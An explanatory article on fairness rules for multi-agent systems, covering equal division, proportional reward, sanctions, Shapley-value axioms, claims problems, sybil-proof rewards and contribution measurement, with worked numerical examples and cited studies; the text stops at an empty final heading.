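# Equal division, proportional reward and the punishment of cheating as fairness rules for artificial agents

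## What do equal shares, proportional reward and punishing cheats mean as rules for an agent?

Fairness rules for artificial agents determine who gets what when software programs or robots work together or share resources, and what happens to those that contribute little or cheat. An agent is anything that can act flexibly and on its own to meet its objectives in some environment, so people can count as agents too. A group of agents that work together is called a multi-agent system. Most of the rules are based on three old ideas: give everyone the same, give each agent a share in proportion to what it put in, and punish cheats.

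Designers of such systems have usually assumed agents that care only about their own payoff. The survey *Fairness in multi-agent systems* (2008), by de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, gives two practical objections to this assumption. People care about getting a fair share, so a system that works with them but ignores fairness may fail at its job. Purely self-interested agents can also earn less than people do. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers separately name a value from $2 to $100 for lost luggage. Both receive the lower figure, with $2 added for the one who named it and $2 taken from the other. Each does best by undercutting the other by a dollar, so two perfectly rational players end up at $2. Human players usually name something near $100 and collect $90 or more.

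### The rules as functions

Take n agents who have together produced a pot worth V, where agent i contributed c_i. Equal division pays every agent

share_i = V / n

and proportional reward pays

share_i = V × c_i / (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n).

Suppose three agents contribute 6, 3 and 1, and the pot comes to 20. If the contributions and the pot are measured in the same units, an agent's net gain is its share minus its contribution.

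| Contribution | Equal share | Net gain | Proportional share | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 3.67 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 5.67 | 2 | 1 |

All three agents gain under either rule, but the largest contributor gains the most under proportional reward and the least under equal division. Proportional reward here returns 2 for every unit contributed, and no contributor loses as long as the pot is larger than the sum of the contributions. Under equal division, an agent loses whenever it contributes more than V/n. If the pot had been 15, the largest contributor would have given 6 and received 5.

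The rules also differ in what an agent must know to apply them. Equal division requires only the number of agents sharing. For proportional reward, the agent also needs a figure for each agent's contribution, all measured on the same scale. If nobody contributed, the proportional formula divides zero by zero, so the programmer has to add a default.

Punishing cheats is a different sort of function. It does not divide the pot; it takes an agent's conduct and returns a loss, called a sanction. The simplest version has a minimum contribution m and a fine f:

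penalty_i = f if c_i < m, otherwise 0.

If m is 2 and f is 5 in the example, with equal division still in place, the smallest contributor's net gain drops from 5.67 to 0.67, the same as the largest contributor's. Until someone sets m, that agent has broken no rule and is at most a free rider, an agent that shares in a joint benefit while contributing little or nothing. Someone also has to detect the breach and carry out the punishment, which may reduce the punisher's own gain, and the formula leaves that out.

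### Who counts as equal

Equal division and proportional reward both satisfy equal treatment of equals, which means that agents that are alike in every respect the rule counts get the same share. Equal division is the special case of proportional reward in which only group membership counts, so c_i = 1 for every agent in the second formula.

Aristotle sets out this idea in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A just distribution, he says, involves at least two people and two things, and the ratio between the things must match the ratio between the people. In the example, the ratio between the first two agents is 6 to 3, which matches their proportional shares of 12 and 6. Aristotle says quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He adds that everyone agrees awards should follow merit, but by merit supporters of democracy mean free status, supporters of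 oligarchy mean wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy mean excellence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) calls giving everyone the same amount "numerical" equality. This is just only when the people are equal in the relevant respects, so debates over who is due what become debates over which cases are equal. The principle of treating equals equally settles very little by itself, since even a rule that paid robots by height would satisfy it. Some philosophers add a presumption of equality, under which everyone gets the same unless a relevant difference justifies something else, and whoever wants unequal shares bears the burden of proof. The usual candidates for such a difference include need, existing rights, special services and efficiency. A programmer could write this as an equal split, V/n, plus a list of approved exceptions, though the hard part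 would be deciding what belongs on the list.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) gives a template for allocation rules: allocate amount R to X if and only if X has attribute Y. For the gains of cooperation, those who want reward to follow desert usually fill in Y with contribution, effort or cost. These can favour different agents. A robot with a better gripper may sort more parcels in the same working hours, while an older one wears out its battery sorting fewer. Rewarding output then rewards the luck of good equipment, much as critics of desert say that paying people for output rewards the luck of talent.

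Other objections to equal shares are that they weaken the incentive to produce and take no account of responsibility. A third, known as levelling down, is that a strict egalitarian would have to prefer an allocation of (1, 1) to one of (1, 10), although nobody is better off in the first. This objection does not apply to the formula V/n, which always divides all of V, but it does apply to an agent whose objective is to minimise inequality, since the agent could reduce inequality by destroying the larger share.

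### Where the psychology comes from

In the 1960s the psychologist J. Stacy Adams turned the proportional idea into a theory of how people react to their pay. People compare the ratio of their outcomes to their inputs with the same ratio for others, and equity holds when

outcome_i / input_i = outcome_j / input_j.

Requiring everyone to have the same ratio of outcomes to inputs is Aristotle's proportion, with people measured by their inputs. For a fixed pot, it gives the proportional formula. Adams thought that people feel anger or guilt when the ratios differ. Under equal division the three agents above have ratios of 1.11, 2.22 and 6.67, so a person in the place of the agent with the lowest ratio should feel angry, and a person in the place of the one with the highest should feel guilty.

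Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, called foundations. At first, a single foundation, fairness/cheating, covered equal shares, proportional reward and the punishment of cheats. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split it into equality and proportionality, after critics had complained that the theory left out concern for equality and an earlier study had found two separable sets of beliefs about distribution. The revised questionnaire, built on data from 25 populations, has six statements for each of six foundations, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The proportionality scale includes "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute." The equality scale includes the view that people who work toward a common goal should share the rewards equally, even if some worked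 harder.

The equality and proportionality scales are separate, so a person can score high on both. Conservatives tended to score higher on proportionality and lower on equality than liberals did, while more religious respondents tended to show the opposite pattern. An agent that acts for many people therefore cannot assume that they share a rule. It is less clear how far the scores apply to small teams, because five of the six equality statements are about money or resources across a whole society and only one is about dividing a joint reward. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, has since given the same questionnaire to language models.

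Atari and colleagues' questionnaire has no separate scale for punishment. The statement "I feel good when I see cheaters get caught and punished" counts toward proportionality, but it fits only loosely. When developing the questionnaire, they ran a factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, on responses from 971 people in India, the United States and Iran. The cheating statement had a loading (the strength of its tie to a group) of 0.40 on proportionality, the lowest of the thirteen statements in that group, and 0.20 on loyalty. The statement that hard-working people should end up with more money had a loading of 0.80 on proportionality. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), which applies the revised theory to 16,123 comments, lists cheating under loyalty, as a vice of betrayal. Philosophers usually discuss punishment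 under retributive justice, separately from distribution. These are good reasons to treat punishing cheats as a third principle rather than a corollary of proportional reward.

### Three standard games

Most experiments on these rules use a few simple games. In the public goods game, each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool, usually by 3, and divides it equally among all players, whatever they put in. If four players have 10 coins each and all contribute everything, each ends with 30. If one keeps its coins, the multiplied pool is 90, so the three contributors get 22.5 each and the free rider has 32.5. If nobody contributes, each has 10. This is a social dilemma, because each coin put in returns only 0.75 to the player who gave it, so a player always earns more by holding back, yet all do better if all contribute.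 The 6-3-1 example under equal division is one round of this game with a multiplier of 2. De Jong and colleagues report that human players often start out cooperating and then contribute less as rounds go by, and that the option to punish brings about cooperation.

A common-pool resource is a shared stock that anyone can draw from and that runs out if too little is put back. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to that limit. They can take 50 tonnes a season indefinitely, which is 10 each under equal division. If they take 80, the lake recovers only to 40. Contribution here mostly means restraint, which is harder to credit than a payment into a pool. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) traces studies of AI agents in this setting to Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage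 shared resources.

The ultimatum game has two players and one round. The first player proposes how to split a sum, say $10. If the second accepts, they split it that way; if the second refuses, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested second player would accept a cent. In an analysis of many experiments, the average offer was 40% of the sum, and second players refused 16% of offers. Refusing an offer of $2 costs the refuser $2 and the proposer $8, so it punishes the proposer at the refuser's own expense. Proportional reward can't determine a fair split in this game, since neither player has contributed anything.

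Equal division specifies a split, but people depart from it when they learn more about each other. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck received 160 usable replies to a survey on splitting money. The average offer from €10 was about 45%. It rose to about 65% when respondents imagined themselves ten times richer than the other player, and fell to about 30% when they imagined themselves ten times poorer. The money was hypothetical, but respondents clearly did not treat richer and poorer players as equals.

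### Equal in what?

Even if everyone agrees to treat all agents as equals, the rule must also specify what should be equal. In the version of strict egalitarianism that Kuppler and colleagues give, it is each party's total stock, whereas V/n equalises only the latest handout. If three agents already hold 0, 0 and 10 and a pot of 20 arrives, equal shares leave them with 6.67, 6.67 and 16.67. To equalise their stocks, the pot would have to be split 10, 10 and 0.

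Tomašev and colleagues propose equal starting budgets for markets in which AI agents trade on behalf of users. Each user would get the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, datasets, specialised tools or priority in the queue. The design borrows from an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin devised as a test of just distribution. The auction succeeds if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own, which Dworkin called the envy test. By design, users could end up with very unequal shares of any one resource, because they want different things.

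The proposal has not been tested. Its main weakness, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, is that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys, so equal budgets need not mean equal bargaining power. People who have no agent, or want none, would need some other arrangement. In the same work, Tomašev and colleagues also want credit to follow contribution. If one agent answers a user with the help of three others, credit should flow back along the chain according to how useful each was. Equal budgets and earnings by contribution can coexist, but the earnings will make the budgets unequal unless someone tops up the smaller ones from time to time.

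Fairness rules can also apply to dividing time. De Jong and colleagues asked 50 staff and students where a shop's robot should wait between two pickup points, A and B, when 60% of customers wanted the item at A. Parking at A gives the shortest average wait, and parking in the middle treats both groups of customers alike. Forty-five of the 50 rejected parking at A, and the typical choice was a spot between A and the middle, which gave the larger group a modest advantage.

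The same problem now arises on the servers that run language models. An agent built on such a model sends a long series of requests to processors that it shares with other agents. Some existing schedulers balance tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, across clients. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, object that a token takes more computing time when the agent has accumulated a long text, and that delays pile up when each request depends on the one before. They measure slowdown instead:

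S_i = (running time on the shared server + waiting time) / running time alone.

Heavy traffic raises S for every agent without treating any of them unfairly. A second measure, U, therefore compares each agent's progress with its progress on an ideal server, which splits its capacity equally among tasks and then splits each task's share equally among that task's agents. U = 1 means the agent got its fair share, and a higher value means it fell behind. For example, if a job takes 5 minutes alone and the ideal split entitles it to half speed, finishing in 10 minutes gives U = 1 and finishing in 20 gives U = 2. Because the ideal server splits capacity by task first, a task does not get a larger share by spawning ten helper agents, though ten separate tasks would still get ten shares.

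Equal slowdown is a proportional rule when delays are counted in minutes. If every job has S = 2, a one-hour job is delayed by an hour and a one-minute job by a minute. Equal waits in minutes would be much harder on short jobs, and something similar happens on real servers. Lee and colleagues found that U was 19–24% higher for jobs with short prompts when half the jobs had prompts of 16,000 tokens and half had 176,000. Keeping an agent's earlier computations in memory between its requests, a common way to save work, gave most agents faster service but made a few wait far longer. The median U fell from 1.4 to 1.0, while the 99th percentile rose from 6.6 to 10.7.

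The paper's scheduler, Duru, moves the agents that are furthest behind to the front. It lowered the 99th percentile by 44.4% on average and kept throughput at 91.8–127.4% of the best existing system's, so this kind of equality reduced throughput only slightly, if at all, on these workloads. U does not reflect what a task is worth or what its user paid. Providers handle payment separately, by selling priority tiers on shared machines.

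## Which axioms lead to equal shares, and which to proportional ones?

The proportional formula assumes that each agent's contribution is a known number. This is true of coins in a pot, but the value of much joint work depends on who else takes part. For example, a robot that holds parts in place adds a lot when it works with a welding robot, and nothing on its own. Cooperative game theory therefore assigns values to groups. A cooperative game lists a worth v(S) for every group S that the agents could form, which is the amount its members could earn without anyone else. The group of all agents, N, earns the pot, v(N). A solution is a rule that turns any such list into a payoff for each agent. Theorists choose between solutions using axioms, which are requirements that a solution must meet in every game.

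### One game, several divisions

Suppose agents A, B and C could earn the following amounts.

| Group | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 120 |

Equal division pays each agent v(N)/n, which is 40. The proportional division value shares the pot in proportion to stand-alone worth, the amount v(i) that agent i could earn alone:

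P_i = v(N) × v(i) / (v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)).

The stand-alone worths add up to 60 and the pot is twice that, so A, B and C receive 20, 40 and 60.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each agent its average marginal contribution, the amount by which a group's worth rises when the agent joins. This amount depends on who is already in the group, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the agents could join.

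| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| **Average** | **35** | **45** | **40** |

C earns the most alone, yet B gets the largest Shapley payoff. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to calculate the value, which shows why. Each group has a dividend, which is what remains of its worth after subtracting the dividends of its smaller subgroups. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members. Here A and B produce 30 more as a pair than they do separately, while C produces nothing extra with either of them alone. All three together produce a further 30. B therefore gets its own 20, half of the pair's 30 and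 a third of the last 30, for a total of 45. C gets its own 30 and a third of the last 30, for a total of 40.

So "in proportion to contribution" has more than one meaning. If contribution means solo work, C contributes most and should get 60. If it means average marginal contribution, B contributes most. The Shapley value is then itself a form of proportional reward, since those averages always add up to the pot. A designer might also measure contribution by how much the group would lose if an agent left. That loss is 70 for A, 80 for B and 60 for C, so C contributes least.

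Under proportional division, A and B receive 60 between them in this game, which is what they could earn without C, so C collects the entire gain from joining them. The proportional formula does not depend on what pairs can earn, so if A and B could earn 61 as a pair, they would still receive 60 and would do better to leave.

Another solution, equal surplus division, first gives each agent its stand-alone worth and then splits the rest equally. Here that leaves 60 to split, so the payoffs are 30, 40 and 50. A mirror-image solution first credits each agent with what the group would lose without it. The credits total 210, which is 90 too much, so each agent gives back 30 and the payoffs are 40, 50 and 30. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) recalls a formula by which, for three agents, the Shapley value is the average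 of these two solutions.

### Shapley's four axioms

Shapley proved that his value is the only solution that satisfies four axioms.

Efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to v(N), so that all of the value is distributed. A designer who wants to build up a reserve, or to hold back part of the reward until enough agents take part, would reject this axiom.

Symmetry requires equal payoffs for two agents that add the same amount to every group they could join. It treats equals equally but compares agents only by what they add to a group's worth, so anyone who thinks need, effort or running costs should also count would object. Symmetry can also be impossible to satisfy. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that if two agents jointly create one indivisible item, such as a committee seat, only one of them can have it.

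Additivity requires that dividing the proceeds of two jobs separately give each agent the same total as dividing them together. Many theorems use a slightly stronger version called linearity, which also covers rescaling. Additivity rules out proportional division. Suppose A and B could earn 10 and 20 alone on one job, and 60 together. On another job they could earn 20 and 10 alone, and 30 together. Proportional division pays them 20 and 40 for the first job and 20 and 10 for the second, or 40 and 50 in all. If they combine the jobs, each could earn 30 alone, so they get 45 each, and A gains 5 just from combining them. A supporter of proportional division has to accept this and give up additivity.

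The null-player axiom is the most controversial. A null player adds nothing to any group, and the axiom gives it nothing. This suits someone worried about free riders, but the axiom applies no matter why the player adds nothing. *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) lists people who would reject it. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls would say that the claims of the worst-off should not depend on their output. Others base a share on need, vulnerability or membership of the group. Applied to a country, the axiom would justify denying social security to unemployed people.

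### From useless agents to destructive ones

Van den Brink (2007), in *Null or Nullifying Players*, showed that equal division follows from almost the same axioms. He replaced the null player axiom with one that gives a payoff of zero to any nullifying player, whose presence reduces the worth of any group to zero. Equal division is the only solution that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, additivity and symmetry.

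This is surprising because the new axiom is about saboteurs and does not mention agents that are merely useless. Shan and Kang (2026) prove a more general result in *Three characterizations of the weighted center of imputations value*, and their proof shows where the equality comes from. For three agents, the proof runs as follows.

1. Take a job that pays 1 if A and B are both present. C is useless. Take a second job that pays 1 only if all three are present.
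2. Subtract the second job from the first, group by group. The difference is 1 for the pair A and B, and zero for every group that contains C. C is therefore a nullifying player in the difference and gets zero.
3. By additivity, C must then receive the same payoff from both jobs.
4. In the second job all three agents are alike, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1/3. C therefore gets 1/3 of the first job too, although nobody needed it there. A and B are alike and split the remaining 2/3.

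The same steps work for larger groups, and additivity extends the result to every game.

Someone who wants saboteurs penalized would object to equal division. Suppose A and B could earn 60 as a pair, nobody can earn anything alone, and C reduces the earnings of any group it joins to zero. All three together earn zero, so equal division pays each of them zero. The Shapley value pays A and B 10 each and charges C 20, because C's arrival destroys 60 in two of the six orders in which the agents can join. It therefore already penalizes agents that do damage, while charging nothing to an agent that only fails to help.

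Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, found the matching axiom for equal surplus division. A dummifying player stops all cooperation in its group but leaves each member able to work alone. They propose that this player should receive its stand-alone worth. Given efficiency, additivity and symmetry, a single further axiom determines which of the three solutions follows.

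| Fourth axiom | Only solution | A, B, C receive |
|---|---|---|
| A player that adds nothing gets nothing | Shapley value | 35, 45, 40 |
| A player that ruins all production gets nothing | Equal division | 40, 40, 40 |
| A player that stops cooperation gets its stand-alone worth | Equal surplus division | 30, 40, 50 |

The dummifying axiom appeals to people who think that everyone owns what they could earn alone, while the gains from cooperation belong to all. Shan and Kang also allow intermediate rules, under which agents keep only a fraction of their stand-alone worth and split the rest of the total equally. If the fraction is one half, the agents keep 5, 10 and 15, share the other 90 equally and end with 35, 40 and 45.

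### Mixing equal division with the Shapley value

A group can also compromise between equal division and the Shapley value by averaging them:

payoff_i = (1 − ε) × Shapley_i + ε × v(N)/n, with ε between 0 and 1.

The mixtures are called egalitarian Shapley values, and the economist Reinoud Joosten introduced them in 1996. With ε = 0.5, the example gives 37.5, 42.5 and 40. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) derives them by relaxing the null-player axiom so that an agent that adds nothing gets ε times an equal share. If ε is 0.3 and three agents divide a pot of 120, an agent that adds nothing gets 12. ε therefore sets a guaranteed minimum, and someone has to choose its value, which could range from 0 for those who reject any payment to free riders to 1 for strict egalitarians.

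Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues show that a much weaker axiom leads to nearly the same family. It requires only that a null player's payoff depend on the size of the pot and not on how the other agents produced it. With efficiency, linearity and symmetry, this allows every mixture of the two solutions, including those with ε below 0 or above 1. These extremes are hard to defend, because a negative ε charges an agent that contributes nothing, and ε = 2 gives A 45 and B 35 in the example, although B's Shapley payoff is larger. Keeping ε between 0 and 1 requires a further axiom that ties higher payoffs to higher productivity.

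Some evidence suggests that people divide money this way. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked participants to split money among three recipients, whose "electronic baskets" were worth different amounts in different combinations. The recipients' quiz performance determined what was in the baskets. Each participant made seven divisions, none of which affected their own pay. A mixture with about 37% of the weight on the Shapley value (ε of about 0.63) explained more than 97% of the variation in average choices and described 93% of the participants better than two rival solutions did. The average choices fitted symmetry and additivity but clearly broke the null-player axiom, since recipients who added nothing still got money.

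The results hardly changed when the researchers handed out the baskets at random. They changed more when the games were presented as stories, such as one about three musicians who earn $900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. The Shapley value is $400, $300 and $200. The stories raised the weight on the Shapley value by about half, which would mean a split of roughly $355, $300 and $245. A designer should therefore not copy one value of ε from one setting to another. Nobody in these games could earn anything alone, so the experiment could not test whether people also reward stand-alone worth. It also could not test proportional division, because the formula would divide by zero.

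### What singles out proportional division

Proportional division fails additivity, so its supporters need other axioms. In *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency*, Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026) found two that are enough. Both describe what happens when the total to be divided changes but every smaller group's worth stays the same.

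- **Homogeneity:** if the pot grows or shrinks by some factor, every payoff changes by the same factor.
- **Normalization:** if the pot shrinks by the sum of all the stand-alone worths, each agent loses exactly its own stand-alone worth.

The proof takes a few lines. Write V for the pot, T for the sum of the stand-alone worths and x_i for agent i's payoff, and cut the pot from V to V − T. By homogeneity the new payoff is x_i × (V − T)/V. By normalization it is x_i − v(i). Setting the two equal gives

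x_i = V × v(i) / T,

which is the proportional formula. In the example, cutting the pot from 120 to 60 must halve A's payoff and also lower it by 10, so the payoff was 20. (If the pot is zero to begin with, homogeneity alone makes every payoff zero.)

Someone who regards a windfall as common property would reject homogeneity. If the pot in the example doubled to 240 but what smaller groups could earn stayed the same, the Shapley value would give each agent 40 more, whereas proportional division would give C 60 more and A 20 more. Critics of desert would not accept the assumption behind normalization, that what an agent could earn alone is a proper baseline for its claim.

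A further objection is that the formula ignores pairs and other intermediate groups, so it does not account for A and B working unusually well together. Funaki and colleagues accept this and defend the formula for its simplicity. With 20 agents, proportional division needs 21 numbers, while the Shapley value needs the worth of 1,048,575 groups, so engineers usually estimate it from samples. In many applications, the worth of a large subgroup is also hard to determine or little better than a guess.

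### When the pot is too small

In the games so far, cooperation produced more than the agents could earn separately. In a claims problem, by contrast, each agent has a claim on a pot that is too small to cover them all. The classic example is a bankrupt firm that cannot repay all its creditors. Suppose three agents have reserved 6, 3 and 1 hours on a server, but it has only 5 hours free.

The proportional rule pays the same fraction of every claim, here one half. A plain equal split would give each agent 1.67 hours, which is more than the smallest agent asked for. The constrained equal awards rule repairs this by making the awards as equal as possible while giving nobody more than its claim:

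award_i = the smaller of c_i and λ,

where c_i is now the claim and λ is a cap set so that the awards use up the pot. With λ = 2, the awards are 2, 2 and 1. The constrained equal losses rule equalises what the agents go without, as far as it can without taking anyone below zero.

| Claim | Proportional | Constrained equal awards | Constrained equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
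| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Constrained equal awards favours small claims and constrained equal losses favours large ones. The proportional rule lies in between, and the self-duality axiom explains why. This axiom requires a rule to give the same result whether it divides what is available or what is missing. In the example, 5 hours are available and 5 are missing, so each agent's award must equal its loss, and everyone gets half its claim. Constrained equal awards violates self-duality because its awards of 2, 2 and 1 mean losses of 4, 1 and 0.

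Funaki and colleagues recall an earlier theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, in which the proportional rule is the only one that satisfies both self-duality and composition. Composition requires the division to be the same whether the pot arrives at once or in stages. If 2 hours come free first and 3 more later, the proportional rule awards 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, then 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3 on the remaining claims, which gives the same totals as dividing all 5 hours at once. Constrained equal awards also satisfies composition in this example, so the choice between the two rules depends on whether one accepts self-duality. Someone who thinks that small claims usually cover essentials, and that losing an hour hurts more when one has few, would reject that axiom.

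### Splitting and merging

Software agents can often create extra identities easily, which adds an argument for proportional shares that has little to do with desert. In the earlier example, three agents contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a pot of 20. If the largest contributor poses as two agents that contributed 3 each, equal division makes four shares of 5, and it collects 10 instead of 6.67. With six identities it would collect 15. Under the proportional rule it gets 12 however many identities it uses.

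In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner takes a reward. Each miner's expected reward is proportional to the computing power it contributes. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves that this proportional rule is the only one that meets five conditions. It never charges miners, pays out the whole reward and does not depend on miners' names. It is also sybil-proof, meaning that nobody gains by splitting into several identities, and it gives miners no reason to merge.

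Two of their other rules show that both conditions matter. One sets shares in proportion to the square root of each contribution, and the other in proportion to its square. The table shows how each rule divides the pot of 20.

| Rule | The 6 under one name | The 6 as two 3s | The 3 and the 1, separate | The 3 and the 1, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 6.67 | 10.00 | 13.33 | 10.00 |
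| Square root | 9.45 | 11.18 | 10.55 | 8.99 |
| Proportional | 12.00 | 12.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Square | 15.65 | 12.86 | 4.35 | 6.15 |

Agents can gain by splitting into several identities if a rule favours small contributors, or by merging if it favours large ones. Only proportional shares avoid both problems, assuming that neither move ever changes a group's total payoff. If the three contributions are split into ten identities of 1 each, every identity gets 2 by symmetry, so the largest contributor's six identities get 12. Splitting the other two agents did not change their joint total, so it did not change the largest contributor's payoff either. Splitting the largest contributor did not change its own total, so it must have had 12 from the start. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a weaker condition on merging.

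The theorem assumes that miners care only about their average reward. If they dislike risk and each reward goes to one winner, no rule that pays anything can meet the conditions, because miners will always want to form pools and share their rewards, as real miners do. Paying every miner its exact fraction of each reward removes the problem.

The Shapley value lacks this protection. If a job worth 60 needs both a welder and a painter, each gets 30. If the painter registers as a primer agent and a topcoat agent, both indispensable, each of the three agents gets 20, so the painter collects 40. File-sharing networks face another version of this trick when new accounts are free.

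Under the proportional rule, an agent can't gain by splitting its claim between false names, but it can gain by exaggerating the claim. In the server example, the agent with a claim of 6 could say it had reserved 12 and raise its award from 3 hours to 3.75. Under constrained equal awards, the same lie wouldn't help because the agent already receives the cap of 2 hours, but splitting its claim into two claims of 3 under different names would raise its total to 2.67. The better rule therefore depends on whether identities or claims are easier to verify.

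### Bargaining over losses

Bankruptcy law in most democracies uses the proportional rule, and people who judge such cases from outside tend to approve of it. Gaertner, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *Against the proportionality principle*, tested whether people who stand to lose money would agree to it. They put students in 90 groups of four and gave the members 5, 10, 15 and 20 euros or pounds. Each group had to hand back 10. A randomly chosen member proposed how to share the loss, and the proposal took effect only if all the others accepted. Otherwise the computer picked another member to propose. If a group had not agreed after 20 minutes, either a random draw among its past proposals or the experimenter decided the split.

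Proportional losses would have been 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only 79 of 675 proposals suggested this split, and groups accepted eight of them. It made up 25 of the 87 first proposals but became less common as bargaining went on. The poorest member rejected it in 49 of 64 cases, and the richest in 9 of 55. Six of the eight successful proposals came from one of the two poorest members.

Constrained equal awards, applied to what the group keeps, would have given losses of 0, 0, 2.5 and 7.5. Gaertner and colleagues compared every proposal with this and several other rules. A compromise with losses of about 0, 1.67, 3.33 and 5 was most often the best match, fitting a third of proposals. Constrained equal awards came next with 29.5%, and the proportional rule had 16.3%.

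Self-interest explains much of this. Every member had a veto, so the poorest could hold out for paying nothing, and under the random draw a stubborn member could hope their own proposal would win. But self-interest does not explain why the two richer members exempted the poorest from the loss in nearly half of their proposals. Many participants apparently thought that someone with 5 should not have to pay.

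Most groups received their starting sums by chance. In 24 groups the sums depended on a quiz, and there the richest member asked to pay less and proposed that the poorest pay more. The quiz had no clear effect on the divisions the groups agreed on. Nobody had contributed to a joint product, so the refusals are evidence about dividing losses in proportion to what people hold, and weaker evidence about dividing rewards in proportion to what people contribute.

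## How can an agent's contribution be measured?

The examples so far gave a number for each agent's contribution. In a working team, someone has to decide what to count. The usual options are what an agent puts in, how hard it works, what it produces, and how much worse the result would be without it.

Input is the easiest to record. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks*, divide a network's AI quota, the amount of AI service its members may use, in proportion to the value of the data each member supplies:

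value = novelty × ln(1 + number of items).

Novelty is 1 for the first 50 items in a new cluster of similar data, 0.5 for later ones and 0 for noise. Value grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so each extra item adds less than the one before. At full novelty, 100 items are worth 4.6 and 1,000 are worth 6.9. A member with 1,000 items could therefore raise its total to 46 by splitting them equally among ten accounts. In simulations with 500 agents, the scheme gave more even rewards per unit of value than three standard ways of allotting quota. This result was almost guaranteed, because the scheme allots quota in proportion to the same measure of value used in the comparison.

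For a software agent, effort could mean processor time or tokens used. Rewarding effort protects an agent that worked hard on a difficult task and failed. It also rewards waste, since an agent that uses 300,000 tokens on a job earns three times as much as one that needs 100,000 for the same job.

An agent's output usually comes in several kinds, and someone has to decide how much weight each kind gets. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted lines of code, design decisions, documents and bug fixes in a simulated software company. In one project the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines and made 3 of the 6 fixes. With weights of 27–40% for code and 15–25% for fixes, the programmer's share ranges from 30.9% to 47.1%. Counting lines also favours needlessly long code.

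### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

The fourth measure, the difference an agent made, has a long history in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring it the most reward. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer published the classic version in 2001. An agent's difference reward is

D_i = team's reward − team's reward if agent i had been absent or had taken a fixed default action.

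If 100 agents all receive the team's reward, one may do something useful and still get a lower reward because others made mistakes. The subtraction removes much of this noise from training. The agent's own action does not affect the subtracted term, so anything that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which replaced the fixed default with the agent's own average behaviour. A central critic, a model trained to predict the team's reward from everyone's actions, estimates what the reward would have been if this agent had acted differently and the others had not. Suppose the team can expect a reward of 10 when a robot carries a box, which it does 75% of the time, and 4 when it waits, which it does the other 25%. The baseline is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.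 Carrying therefore scores +1.5 and waiting scores −4.5, so the robot learns to carry more often. These scores average to zero over the robot's own behaviour, which makes them useful for learning but means they can't be used to divide a shared reward.

Difference rewards can be paid out, but they rarely add up to the total reward available. Suppose a job is worth 1 and either of two agents could do it alone. Removing either agent leaves the value unchanged, so both get zero. The Shapley value gives each agent one half, because whoever joins first adds 1 and each agent is first in half of the possible orders. If the job needs both agents, removing either one loses the full value, so the difference rewards are 1 each and total 2, twice what the job is worth.

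| The job | Pot | Difference reward, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent could do it alone | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both agents are needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first case also occurs in teams of language models. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) found that when two agents supplied equivalent information, either could rebuild the result without the other, so tests that removed one agent at a time underrated both.

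### When one owner runs two copies

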